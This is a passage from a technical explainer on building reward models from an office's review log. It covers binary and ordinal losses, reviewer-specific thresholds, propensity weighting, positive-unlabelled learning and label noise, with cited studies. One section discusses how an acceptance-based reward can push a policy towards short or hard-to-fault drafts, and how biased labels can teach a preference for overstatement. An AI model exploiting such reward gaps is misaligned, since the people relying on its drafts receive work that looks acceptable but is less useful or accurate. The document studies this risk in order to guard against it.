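Jung and colleagues' experiments are closer to a review log. Their method, binary classifier optimisation (BCO), uses the policy's log-ratio as the score in a logistic loss and adds the reward shift and the prompt weights. In one experiment, most of the approvals came from one task and most of the rejections from another. When only a quarter of the training prompts had both labels, training with KTO made the policy worse at the task that supplied most of the rejections, as did training with BCO without the prompt weights. With the weights, BCO improved the policy at every mixture they tried.

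They also simulated user feedback by treating a helpfulness score of 5 as an approval and anything lower as a rejection. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with a plain logistic loss beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers 12.2% of the time, and adding both corrections raised this to 16.2%. The models were small and GPT-4 judged the answers, but the results suggest that a mismatch between prompts does more harm than the lack of pairs.

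Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, warn that when labels are unbalanced, BCO's reward shift can drift towards the scores of whichever label dominates a batch, so they keep a separate running average for each label. At the office's approval rate, 42% of batches of eight would contain no rejections.

KTO has become more established than BCO. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, includes KTO among its main methods (*KTO Trainer*) but still lists BCO as experimental. Developers continue to choose KTO even when they could have used pairs. *Bathys* (2026) compared KTO with DPO, which uses pairs, by testing AI agents that search the web on 200 difficult questions. For a 9-billion-parameter model, KTO raised accuracy from 53.5% to 57.0%, while DPO lowered it to 49.5%. At 27 billion parameters, KTO scored 66.5% and DPO 63.5%, a difference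 of six questions. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), KTO and DPO learned from the same pool of programs, and their results differed by no more than 0.012 on any of seven measures scored from 0 to 1.

The choice between KTO and DPO therefore seems to matter less than the source of the labels. If the office wants a reward model rather than a new policy, the simplest way to start is to train an explicit one with a weighted logistic loss.

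### Reject, edit and approve as ordered labels

A model of approvals and rejections leaves out the edits. Ordinal regression includes them by treating the three decisions as steps on one scale. It gives each draft a single score r and places two cut-points on the scale, c₁ below c₂:

- P(reject) = σ(c₁ − r)
- P(edit) = σ(c₂ − r) − σ(c₁ − r)
- P(approve) = 1 − σ(c₂ − r)

The loss for each draft is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reviewer's actual decision.

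| Score | Cut-points | Reject | Edit | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 and −0.5 | 12% | 26% | 62% |
| 1 | −2 and −0.5 | 5% | 13% | 82% |
| 0 | −1 and 0.5 | 27% | 35% | 38% |

The second row is a better draft. The third row is the original draft with a stricter reviewer, whose cut-points are both 1 higher.

Training can fit the cut-points together with the scores, so the developer doesn't have to choose them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues for this approach in a related setting, where annotators say how strongly they prefer one response to another. In earlier methods, developers decided by hand how large a score difference each grade of preference should represent.

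### Whether an edit lies between the other two

In the choice model, whether a reviewer edits or rejects a draft depends partly on how easy it is to repair. A reviewer may edit a draft worth 2 that is easy to repair and reject one worth 3.5 that isn't. Ordinal regression ranks approved drafts above edited ones and edited drafts above rejected ones, so it will push the edited draft's score above the rejected one's, even though the edited draft is worse.

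Some edited drafts also deserve the top score. If a specialist adds a client's retirement date learned in a phone call, the original draft may have been perfect given its inputs.

Edited drafts probably rank between approved and rejected ones on average. To check, the office could have a specialist rate 30 drafts from each group from 1 to 10 without seeing the original decisions. If the ratings of the edited drafts don't fall in between, the office should drop the ordering. If they do but vary widely, it may help to split the edited drafts by type of edit. An edit that only rewords the draft could count as a step just below approval, and one that reverses its conclusion as a step just above rejection.

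Ordinal regression assumes that whatever makes a draft less likely to be rejected also makes it more likely to be approved untouched, and by the same amount on the logistic scale. As a second check, a developer can test this assumption on the log by training one classifier to separate rejections from all other decisions and another to separate untouched approvals from all other decisions, then comparing the two. For example, if reviewers edit longer drafts more often, and both reject them and approve them untouched less often, a single scale can't represent the effect of length.

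Edits also supply the valid pairs, so a developer can use them in two losses. The pairwise loss on the draft and the final text trains the model on differences between outputs for the same prompt, while the ordinal loss on all 1,000 decisions sets the general level of the scores. If the ranking of edits between approvals and rejections looks doubtful, the developer can leave edits out of the ordinal loss.

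### Separate cut-points for each reviewer

In the table of probabilities, raising both cut-points by 1 has exactly the same effect as lowering the draft's score by 1. If the model uses the same cut-points for every reviewer, it will therefore give lower scores to whichever drafts a strict reviewer handles.

The solution is to give each reviewer their own two cut-points and keep one score for the draft, so that reviewers can differ in habits as well as strictness. If the outputs had a score of 0, the lawyers in Hayati and colleagues' study, who edited often and rejected almost nothing, would have cut-points of −3.9 and −0.3, compared with −1.7 and −0.7 for all the professionals together. This comparison assumes that both groups received equally good outputs.

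That assumption is the weak point. If one specialist handles all the pension transfers, the office can't tell from the log whether the specialist is strict and the drafts are good, or the specialist is lenient and the drafts are bad. It can tell these cases apart only if its specialists review comparable work, which it can arrange by assigning requests at random or by having a second specialist also judge some of the drafts.

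A reviewer's cut-points are also hard to estimate from few decisions. If a specialist reviewed 250 drafts and rejected 20, their lower cut-point is uncertain by about half a point either way. Pulling each reviewer's cut-points towards the office average, more strongly for those with fewer decisions, makes it less likely that a reviewer who happened to get good drafts for a month will be mistaken for a lenient one.

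One way to learn a single reviewer's taste is to treat everyone else's texts as rejections, but this penalises much of what makes a text good, because users share most of those qualities. Ma and colleagues found this problem when they tried a version of the method with users' writing histories. They corrected it by estimating how much the users have in common and subtracting that part of the penalty. Without this correction, specialist 1's model in the office would learn to penalise the correct figures in specialist 2's reports.

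### WildReward: ordered labels from users' replies

The largest test of ordinal regression on this kind of feedback is *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which trained reward models on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The users never pressed an approve button, so a language model inferred each user's opinion of a response from their next message. It sorted these messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. It chose neutral unless the evidence was strong.

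In a preliminary sample of 10,000 messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. This is almost the reverse of the office's log, probably because people complain about a chatbot's mistakes but seldom thank it. Peng and colleagues reclassified as positive about 12,000 neutral messages that were close in topic and time to a clearly positive one. They left out the remaining neutral messages, as a developer might leave out drafts with no decision, and kept about 186,000 labels.

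The reward model estimates the probabilities that the label is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected level. With the office's three decisions, the same rule would be 1 + P(not rejected) + P(approved), which gives a score from 1 to 3. A draft with a 12% chance of being rejected, a 26% chance of being edited and a 62% chance of being approved would score 1 + 0.88 + 0.62 = 2.5.

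Peng and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with eight conventional reward models on public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | WildReward, 8 billion parameters | Range of the eight conventional models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 84.8–95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 70.5–92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 71.5–80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 42.1–62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 59.2–64.6% |
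| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 60.6–64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 59.7–70.2% |

WildReward came first on two of the seven measures and second to last on RewardBench. Its best result was on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one with a more attractive style. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long, wrong answers that may impress annotators. But some of the advantage may come from WildReward's base model, Qwen3, which is newer than the language models behind the eight others. The table has no Qwen3 model trained on pairs for comparison.

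They also argue that ordered labels make scores comparable between prompts. On 948 held-out responses, WildReward was much better than conventional models at separating satisfied from dissatisfied users. However, the same procedure labelled both the training and test data, which favours WildReward. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's independent test, the responses WildReward selected had an average helpfulness of 3.24. The averages for six ordinary reward models, one of them built on Qwen3 and trained on pairs, ranged from 3.20 to 3.33. WildReward therefore did about as well as the others, even though it was trained without comparisons.

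Jung and colleagues' inequality shows that a model can learn to rank responses from only two labels, although four levels provide more detail. Peng and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a classifier with two labels can't rank responses and so can't serve as a reward model.

A small number of systematic labeling errors had a large effect. When a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, the user often complains, and the complaint becomes a negative label. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. With the corrections, the smaller WildReward model scored a proper refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5% without them. On harmless requests, however, it scored the helpful answer higher only 72% of the time, down from 97%.

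Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size and found that models trained on data from ten times as many users were consistently more accurate. They suggest that a varied group gives more robust feedback. Each user's habits also have less influence when there are more users. The office has four reviewers, so its reward model will probably be worse at predicting what people in general like. That matters less if its purpose is to learn the standards of those four.

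### What predicting acceptance taught early developers

Developers of coding assistants had large logs of single decisions before most offices had any. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied two weeks of records from 535 Microsoft programmers who used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types. The programmers accepted about a fifth of the 168,807 suggestions they saw. Continuing to type counted as a rejection.

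The researchers trained a model to predict acceptance so that Copilot could hide suggestions that people would probably reject. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.78 for programmers it had not seen before. It rose to 0.795 when the researchers added each programmer's identity and tested on new sessions by the same people. A model with no information about the suggestion still reached 0.63, so part of the full model's success came from information about the situation rather than the suggested code. In a test on past records, the full system could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, about 95% of which programmers had rejected.

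In a smaller study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. Including these labels raised the accuracy of predictions from 62% to 84%. A log of texts and decisions doesn't record what the programmer was doing, so a reward model trained on it will score some code too low because the programmer was distracted.

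Mozannar and colleagues then tested whether Copilot would favour short suggestions if it chose which ones to show by predicted acceptance. They suspected it would, because the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and had an acceptance model score the pieces. When the prompt already contained some of the solution's code, the highest-scoring piece was in the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. When the prompt contained only the problem's description, the model did not favour short pieces.

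The experiment is limited because its model learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been mostly short, and nobody trained a policy on the model's scores. The developers of the code editor Cursor later trained a policy with an acceptance reward. But the reasoning applies to any single label that records whether a person objected, because a draft with less in it gives a reviewer less to object to, even if it is also less useful.

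In the office, this pressure towards short drafts could compete with a pressure towards long ones, since reviewers may overlook faults in long reports. Which is stronger will depend on the reviewers. The office can find out by cutting some approved reports off after each paragraph and scoring each shortened version with the reward model. If a report scores higher without its second half, the reward model isn't ready for use.

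## Correcting for missing and mistaken labels

The office's log holds 1,000 decisions, but suppose its AI system wrote 1,200 drafts in that time. An automatic check withheld 50 of them because they cited no source, so no specialist saw them. Specialists opened another 150 and recorded nothing, perhaps because they decided to write those reports themselves. Some of the 1,000 recorded decisions are also wrong, such as a tired specialist's approval of a faulty draft.

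Each of these faults needs a different correction. A developer can often make up for the 150 unjudged drafts by giving more weight to judgements of similar ones. This doesn't work for the 50 withheld drafts if specialists never see similar drafts. Reweighting also doesn't fix a wrong decision, for which the developer needs an estimate of how often such errors occur or new evidence about the draft.

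### Giving more weight to rare judgements

The drafts people judge are seldom a fair sample of the drafts a system writes. Statisticians call the resulting distortion selection bias. Suppose the office makes recording a decision optional, and its system writes 600 annual statements and 400 pension transfer reports. The specialists would approve 90% of the statements and half of the transfer reports if they judged them all, but they record far more decisions on statements:

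| Kind of draft | Drafts | Would approve | Chance of a recorded decision | Decisions | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 600 | 540 | 0.5 | 300 | 270 |
| Transfer report | 400 | 200 | 0.1 | 40 | 20 |

Approvals make up 290 of the 340 decisions, or 85%, although the specialists would approve only 74% of the 1,000 drafts.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by giving each judgement a weight of 1/e. Here e is the feedback propensity, the chance that a person records a judgement on an output, whatever they think of it. Each judgement on a statement counts twice, and each judgement on a transfer report counts ten times. The weighted approvals come to 270 × 2 + 20 × 10 = 740 out of 1,000, which is correct. To train a reward model, a developer multiplies the loss on each example by its weight.

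The method has long been common in recommender systems, where users rate only a few of the available items. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that the weighted estimate is unbiased when the estimated propensities equal the true ones. Even then, uneven weights make the estimate less precise. In the example, 40 decisions represent 400 drafts, and the full set of 340 decisions is about as informative as 192 equally weighted ones.

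If the automatic check withheld every transfer report, their propensity would be 0, and there would be no decisions to weight. The log would contain only decisions about statements, with an approval rate of 90%, and nothing in it would show that transfer reports were missing. The office can prevent this by sending a few withheld drafts, chosen at random, to a specialist. If the specialist judged ten of the 50 drafts without a source, each of the ten would have a propensity of 0.2 and a weight of 5.

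The method also fails if people's opinions of a draft affect whether they record a decision on it. Suppose the specialists record a decision on 18% of the bad transfer reports but only 2% of the good ones. They still judge 40 of the 400, so the estimated propensity for transfer reports is still 0.1. But now only 4 of the 40 decisions are approvals, and the weighted approval rate for all drafts falls to 58%. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a cautious remedy from earlier work, which assumes that the true propensity lies within a chosen range of the estimate and trains against the worst case in that range. It would be better for the software to require a decision on a small random sample of drafts, so that the office could compare those decisions with the voluntary ones and adjust its propensities.

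### Learning from likes alone

Many products record only a positive action, such as copying an answer. People who copy an answer probably like it, but people who don't copy it may like it too. Treating every uncopied answer as a rejection therefore produces many false negatives. Positive-unlabelled learning deals with such data, in which some examples have a positive label and the rest have none.

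The simplest assumption is that people mark a constant share c of the outputs they like. Then

P(marked) = c × P(liked)

and dividing by c recovers the chance that people like an output. A developer who only wants to rank outputs doesn't even need to know c, because dividing every number by the same constant leaves their order unchanged.

The assumption is often false. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, gives the example of search advertisements, where a click depends partly on the advertisement's position on the page. How much this matters for a reward model depends on what affects the propensity. If people copy answers to factual questions more often than replies in casual conversation, the propensity varies by prompt, but the ranking of answers to any one prompt is still correct, so best-of-n selection would be unaffected. The ranking can be wrong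 when the propensity varies between answers to the same prompt. For example, people may copy a table more often than a paragraph they like just as much, and a reward model trained on copying will then favour tables.

Wang and colleagues propose a method called ImplicitRM for propensities that vary from one output to another. They treat the signal in the log as a product:

mark = preference × action

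Preference is 1 if the user likes the output and 0 otherwise. Action is 1 if the user is disposed to give feedback on it and 0 otherwise. A mark appears only if both are 1, so every output belongs to one of four groups. The log identifies only the first. Suppose that people like a certain output with probability p = 0.7 and that its feedback propensity is e = 0.4:

| Group | Chance beforehand | Chance if the output has no mark |
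|---|---|---|
| Liked, user acts | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0 |
| Liked, user doesn't act | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Disliked, user disposed to act | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Disliked, user doesn't act | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.25 |

The output has no mark with probability 0.72, and dividing the last three probabilities by 0.72 gives the right-hand column. An unmarked output of this kind is liked with probability 0.58, so training on it as a plain rejection would be a mistake.

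ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model, one to estimate p and the other to estimate e. The loss for the first is

loss = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

where w is the current probability that the user likes the output. For a marked output, w = 1. For an unmarked one,

w = p(1 − e) / (1 − pe)

which is 0.58 in the example. The second network has the same loss with the roles of p and e exchanged. Each round of training first calculates the group probabilities from the current estimates, then holds them fixed while it updates both networks.

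### How well ImplicitRM did on simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues compared ImplicitRM with 14 other methods on three public datasets. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain:

| Dataset and rating | Unmarked treated as disliked | Best of the 14 other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback, overall quality | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
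| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Inverse propensity weighting scored 0.06, 0.15 and 0.59. Overall, this was little better than no correction, because in this test the method still treated unmarked outputs as dislikes. ImplicitRM only slightly outperformed the best alternative, and other methods had a lower average absolute error on two of the three datasets.

ImplicitRM's advantage over the uncorrected reward model was greatest when people marked few of the outputs they liked. On UltraFeedback, the difference in R² was about 0.65 when they marked a tenth of those outputs and 0.10 when they marked nine-tenths. The researchers also trained policies against the reward models and had another language model judge whether the answers to harmful requests were safe. On one safety benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter policy gave safe answers 88% of the time with ImplicitRM, 84%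 with the best alternative and 77% with the uncorrected reward model.

Wang and colleagues simulated users' copying and skipping in these experiments. They split existing ratings at the median into liked and disliked, and made the chance of acting depend only on the true label. They then added or removed marks at random to reach the share they wanted. As described, this gave every liked output the same chance of a mark, whether it answered a factual question or continued a conversation. The experiments therefore tested the constant share that simpler methods assume, and left out the variation between outputs that ImplicitRM is meant to handle.

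If a constant share of liked outputs is marked, a reward model that treats unmarked outputs as dislikes predicts values that are too low but in roughly the right order. The low values reduce R² but would not affect best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order. The safety results suggest that ImplicitRM improved more than just the general level of the scores, but they come from only 20 steps of policy training.

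### Two explanations for the same marks

Wang and colleagues prove that their preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from the true preferences. The theorem requires the group probabilities to be correct. But ImplicitRM calculates those probabilities from its own estimates of p and e, so the theorem assumes the result that training is supposed to produce.

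The log alone isn't enough to determine that answer. A mark appears 28% of the time if p = 0.7 and e = 0.4, if those two values are swapped, or if p = 0.28 and e = 1. Training can't correct the swapped estimates because each update leaves them unchanged. Under the original pair, w is 1 for a marked output and 0.58 for an unmarked one, so its average is 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 0.58 = 0.70 and the preference estimate stays at 0.7. Under the swapped pair, w is 0.17 for an unmarked output, so the average is 0.40 and the estimate stays at 0.4.

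If the preference and propensity networks exchange roles, the reward model can reverse the ranking of two outputs. Suppose the first output has a preference of 0.7 and a propensity of 0.4, while the second has a preference of 0.5 and a propensity of 0.8. People like the first more, but after the swap the reward model scores it 0.4 and the second 0.8.

Wang and colleagues don't discuss this problem, and nothing in their design prevents it. The two networks have the same architecture, receive the same input and minimise mirror-image losses, so only their random starting values determine which one learns preference. If they started out identical, they would stay identical, and both would settle at the square root of 0.28, or 0.53. Both would then rank outputs by how often people mark them, which is the correct order when the propensity is constant. This may partly explain why the method did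 well in the simulations, but it wouldn't help with real users who copy tables more often than paragraphs.

This difficulty is well known in positive-unlabelled learning. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call the task "ill-defined" when the propensity (the chance that a positive example gets labelled) is unknown, because a label could equally well be missing because the example is unlikely to be positive or because positives like it are rarely labelled.

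Correcting for missing labels can make predictions worse if the propensity model uses too many inputs. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, examined diagnoses that may come after a study has ended, so that some patients with a condition never get a label. They simulated 4,000 people with four characteristics each. Two determined whether a person had the condition, and the other two determined how soon a doctor would diagnose it. When both the condition model and the propensity model could use all four, the average ROC-AUC was 0.57, barely better than guessing. Treating every undiagnosed person as healthy gave 0.81. When the propensity model could use only the two characteristics that affected diagnosis, the average ROC-AUC was 0.90, as good as training on the true conditions.

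The failure was even worse when the timing of diagnosis was unrelated to a person's characteristics. Every other method reached 0.90, while the unrestricted pair of models scored 0.24, which means it mostly ranked healthy people above ill ones. Weng and Engelhard found that the propensity model often learned who had the condition, which left the condition model with the wrong task. These models were much simpler than ImplicitRM's, but they could swap roles in the same way.

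A developer could copy the restriction that worked by giving the propensity model only the reviewer, the hour, the queue length and the kind of request, while the preference model reads the draft. Bekker and Davis propose this kind of limit and say it is often reasonable, since the person giving labels may have seen or used only some of the information. The limit would be wrong here if the draft's format affects whether people respond. The office could also measure the propensity by requiring a random sample of people to answer. If people mark 28% of outputs of a certain kind, and those in the sample like 70%, the propensity is 0.28/0.7, or 0.4.

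### Why recorded rejections help

A review log that stores rejections as well as approvals avoids most of this problem. With a preference of 0.7 and a propensity of 0.4, reviewers approve 28% of drafts, reject 12% and leave 60% undecided. With the two values swapped, they still approve 28% but reject 42% and leave 30% undecided, so the recorded rejections distinguish the two cases. In the first case, dividing approvals by all decisions gives 28/40, or 70%, which is the true preference.

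This calculation assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied reviewers are equally likely to respond. If dissatisfied reviewers responded 80% of the time instead of 40%, they would reject 24% of drafts, and the estimate would fall to 28/52, or 54%. An office can largely avoid needing this assumption by making the software require a decision before a report goes out. The propensity is then close to 1 for every draft that a specialist opens. Wrong decisions become the bigger problem, and reviewers who are forced to decide may do so carelessly.

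### Labels flipped at random

The simplest model of label noise is that each label has the same chance ε of being the opposite of what it should be. For a preference pair in which careful reviewers would prefer text A with probability q, the log shows a preference for A with probability

(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

If q is 90% and ε is 20%, the logged rate is 74%. As long as ε is below 50%, the better text still wins more often, so this noise shrinks the differences between scores without reversing them. In this example, the difference falls from 2.2 points to 1.0.

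*Robust DPO*, a variant of direct preference optimisation that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, removes this shrinkage by changing the loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

The same formula works for an explicit reward model. If the model scores the truly better text one point higher, its loss is 0.31 for the right label and 1.31 for the wrong one. With ε at 20%, the corrected loss is −0.02 if the recorded label is right and 1.65 if it is wrong. Since 80% of labels are right, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as with clean labels.

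The corrected loss can be negative, and on any single pair it keeps falling without limit as the gap between the scores grows. A large network that has memorised its training pairs could therefore push their scores apart indefinitely, so a developer needs to stop training early or penalise extreme scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that ε lies between 5% and 20% for most human annotation. If ε is 50%, the denominator is 0 and the labels contain no information.

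Approvals in a review log need a different version, because the two kinds of error are so unequal. Suppose, as before, that reviewers approve 97% of good drafts and catch only 13.6% of bad ones. Then

P(approved) = 0.864 + 0.106 × P(good)

A draft with a 90% chance of being good gets approved 96% of the time, and one with a 50% chance gets approved 92% of the time. A correction can scale this 4-point difference back up to 40 points, but it also amplifies the random variation in the data.

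### How much random noise a model can tolerate

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, worked out when training on noisy pairs with DPO or two related losses still produces an accurate model. They considered randomly flipped labels and uncertain labels, where annotators choose more randomly the closer the two responses are in value.

The result depends on how the language model represents the examples internally. If examples with the same correct answer lie close together and far from those with the other answer, the error rate can stay near zero for almost any ε below 50%, given enough data. If the two groups overlap, the amount of data needed to tolerate noise grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². That factor is 2.8 at 20% noise and 25 at 40%. For the careless reviewers above, 0.106 takes the place of 1 − 2ε by the same reasoning,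 and the factor is about 90.

Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements that either fit or don't fit a certain behaviour, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. When the model separated the two groups of statements well, accuracy held up until the noise was quite high, but when it separated them poorly, accuracy began to fall steadily at low noise levels. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups better and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less well and tolerated less.

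They suggest that developers check how well separated the preferred and rejected responses are before training, by comparing their average internal representations. An office should compare responses to one kind of request at a time, since statements and transfer reports would look well separated whatever their quality. The theory covers a fairly early stage of training and a choice between two fixed answers, which is far simpler than comparing two reports.

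It also covers only random errors. Im and Li expect the result to hold with the average error rate when rates differ between examples. That seems safe only if the error rate doesn't depend on the text's content.

### Errors that favour one kind of text

Suppose a log contains 1,000 pairs of reports, and in each pair one report states its conclusion cautiously and the other overstates it. Careful reviewers would prefer the cautious report in 60% of the pairs. If 20% of the labels flip at random, the cautious report still wins 56%. Suppose instead that hurried reviewers miss the overstatement in a third of the 600 pairs where it should have led them to choose the cautious report. The log again has 200 wrong labels, but the cautious report wins only 40% of the pairs, and a reward model will learn to prefer overstatement.

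More data doesn't reduce this error, and the corrected loss makes it worse. With ε at 20%, the correction adjusts the 40% to (0.40 − 0.20)/0.60, or 33%, which is further from the true value.

Small biases of this kind can matter if they recur. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which considers how annotators' condition affects their choices, gives the example of a shift from 50% to 53% in favour of one style. That shift adds only 0.12 points, but it applies to every response in that style, whereas random errors on single pairs mostly cancel out.

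Real errors are probably a mixture of random and systematic ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds signs of noise in public preference datasets regardless of who or what labelled them, and argues that it is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that real annotation errors tend to be systematic in tasks with checkable answers. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines a loss that allows for label noise with weights based on the feedback propensity, so one method can address both missing and mistaken labels. The method still needs a good estimate of where the mistakes are, which a log of decisions alone rarely provides.

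### Reviewing a sample again

The most direct way to find mistaken labels is blind re-review, in which a second specialist judges a draft without knowing the first decision. The specialist should have enough time and the same source files. The drafts should include some that were rejected as well as those that were approved, so that the task gives no hint of the earlier decision.

Suppose the office picks 100 of its 700 approvals at random and the second specialist finds serious faults in 12. The best estimate is that 84 of the 700 have serious faults. The 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 130 approvals. Halving that margin would take about 280 re-reviews in total.

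The office can often learn more by sampling some approvals at a higher rate than others. Suppose specialists made 100 approvals in under a minute and took longer over another 600. The office re-reviews 50 from each group and finds 15 faults among the quick approvals and 2 among the slow ones. Each quick approval in the sample stands for 2 and each slow one for 12, so the estimate is 15 × 2 + 2 × 12 = 54 faulty approvals. This is inverse propensity weighting again, but here the office knows the propensities exactly because it chose them.

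The second specialist also makes mistakes. Suppose they object to 12 of 100 approved drafts. If they catch 60% of faulty drafts and never object to a good one, the estimate is that 20 of the 100 are faulty. If they also object to 5% of good drafts, the estimate drops to about 13. Some objections may be a matter of taste, so the office should ask the specialist to name the fault in each draft and count only faults that a colleague can confirm from the sources.

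The audit is most useful for showing where the errors are. A random sample of 100 approvals would contain about 86 statements and 14 transfer reports. If 7 of the 12 faults were in transfer reports, half of the transfer approvals would be wrong, compared with 6% of the statement approvals. Fourteen drafts are too few for a reliable estimate, so the office could re-review more transfer reports next. If the pattern holds, a developer could train on each unchecked transfer approval as half an approval and half a rejection, instead of assuming the same 12% error rate for every approval.

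There are only 80 rejections, so the office can and should re-review them all. Checking only the approvals would change some of them to rejections without correcting any mistaken rejections, making the reward model harsher than the specialists.

### Whether the work lasted

Later events can also confirm or correct a label without another review. If a client returns a report because of a wrong tax rate, the approval was a mistake. If a colleague reuses the report unchanged a year later, the approval was probably sound.

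The absence of a complaint is weaker evidence. Some clients never notice an error, and others have not had time to. This is the same problem as Weng and Engelhard's undiagnosed patients. Clients have had less time to complain about a report approved last week than about one approved last year, so a reward model trained on complaints could learn to favour outputs from the latest version of the policy.

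Weng and Engelhard tested whether modeling the timing explicitly helps, and concluded that it is worthwhile only when labels go missing selectively and nobody knows which features are responsible. In the office, a simple rule might be enough. If nine out of ten complaints arrive within 60 days, the developer can leave out approvals less than 60 days old and treat the rest as somewhat more reliable than before.

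### What people write next

A reviewer's or client's next message often shows what they thought of the work. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team uses such messages on a large scale. The data came from senior software engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. The team had a language model infer the user's opinion from each reply, such as "Still doesn't work". WildReward did the same with chatbot conversations.

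The judge had to quote the words that supported each label and choose neutral when in doubt. It labelled 535,737 rounds, each containing a user's message and the assistant's response. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers usually moved on to the next task.

The judge also recorded whether each evaluation was fair, separately from whether it was positive or negative, which is useful because a user can blame an assistant that followed instructions correctly. It rated 98.9% of the evaluations as reasonable, and found that the user had unfairly blamed the assistant in about 0.8% of the negative ones. These figures are encouraging, but they come from the same language model that assigned the labels, and it could repeat a user's mistake. The evaluations also came from senior engineers, who can usually tell whether code works,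 whereas a pension client may not notice a wrong charge.

The Qwen Team then used the labels to train a policy. Their method, Span-KTO, applies the KTO loss separately to the assistant's response to each request, and imitates the responses with neutral labels. They compared it with plain imitation of the same conversations:

| Benchmark | Imitation | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54.2% | 59.8% |
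| Aone-bench (the company's own engineering tasks) | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench (following instructions in a code project) | 62.3% | 67.4% |

Since both methods learned from the same conversations, the gains suggest that the inferred labels contained useful information. But some ways of using the labels hurt performance. In a separate test on three software benchmarks, plain imitation averaged 41.8%. Dropping the responses that users had objected to lowered the average to 37.2%, and halving their weight instead lowered it to 35.1%. Reducing their weight by a fifth raised the average to 44.4%. Most of a response can be good even if a user objects to it, so a complaint should not count against all of it.

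The Qwen Team chose not to train a reward model on this feedback. They argue that users' intentions vary too much for one fixed model to capture, and that a policy would learn to exploit the gap between the model and those intentions. The results therefore support follow-up messages as a source of labels, but do not show how accurate a reward model trained on them would be.

The office can most safely use later evidence, such as a client's reply, to correct existing decisions. When a client writes back to question a charge, a developer can attach the message to the approval and have a specialist check whether the draft was wrong. The log should keep both the original decision and the correction, because comparing them is the office's best way to see what its reviewers tend to miss.

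## What a small set of expert preferences can teach a reward model

Even before the office removes ungrounded edits and doubtful labels, it has only 220 preference pairs and 780 single labels, all from four people. Developers of public reward models use tens of thousands to millions of comparisons. In a situation closer to the office's, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, built a reward model for writing quality from 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited.

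### The writers and their edits

The edits come from LAMP, a dataset the same researchers introduced in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). Three AI models wrote short passages, mostly fiction, and 18 people with formal training in creative writing edited them. The writers labeled each change with one of seven faults, such as cliché, needless explanation or awkward phrasing. The 2024 version contains 8,035 changes to 1,057 paragraphs, or about eight per paragraph. A later version has 1,282 paragraphs.

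Editing a batch of 25 paragraphs took a writer about three hours and paid $100. At that rate, 1,000 paragraphs take about 120 hours and cost $4,000.

The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it. One writer's median score before editing was 7 and another's was 2, so the researchers adjusted the scores to give every writer the same average and spread. This adjustment assumes that every writer received equally good text, as does using separate cut-points for each reviewer.

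Writers edited the paragraphs they had scored lower more heavily, but the correlation was only −0.31, so the amount of editing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores. An office that never asked for scores therefore can't reconstruct them from edit distances.

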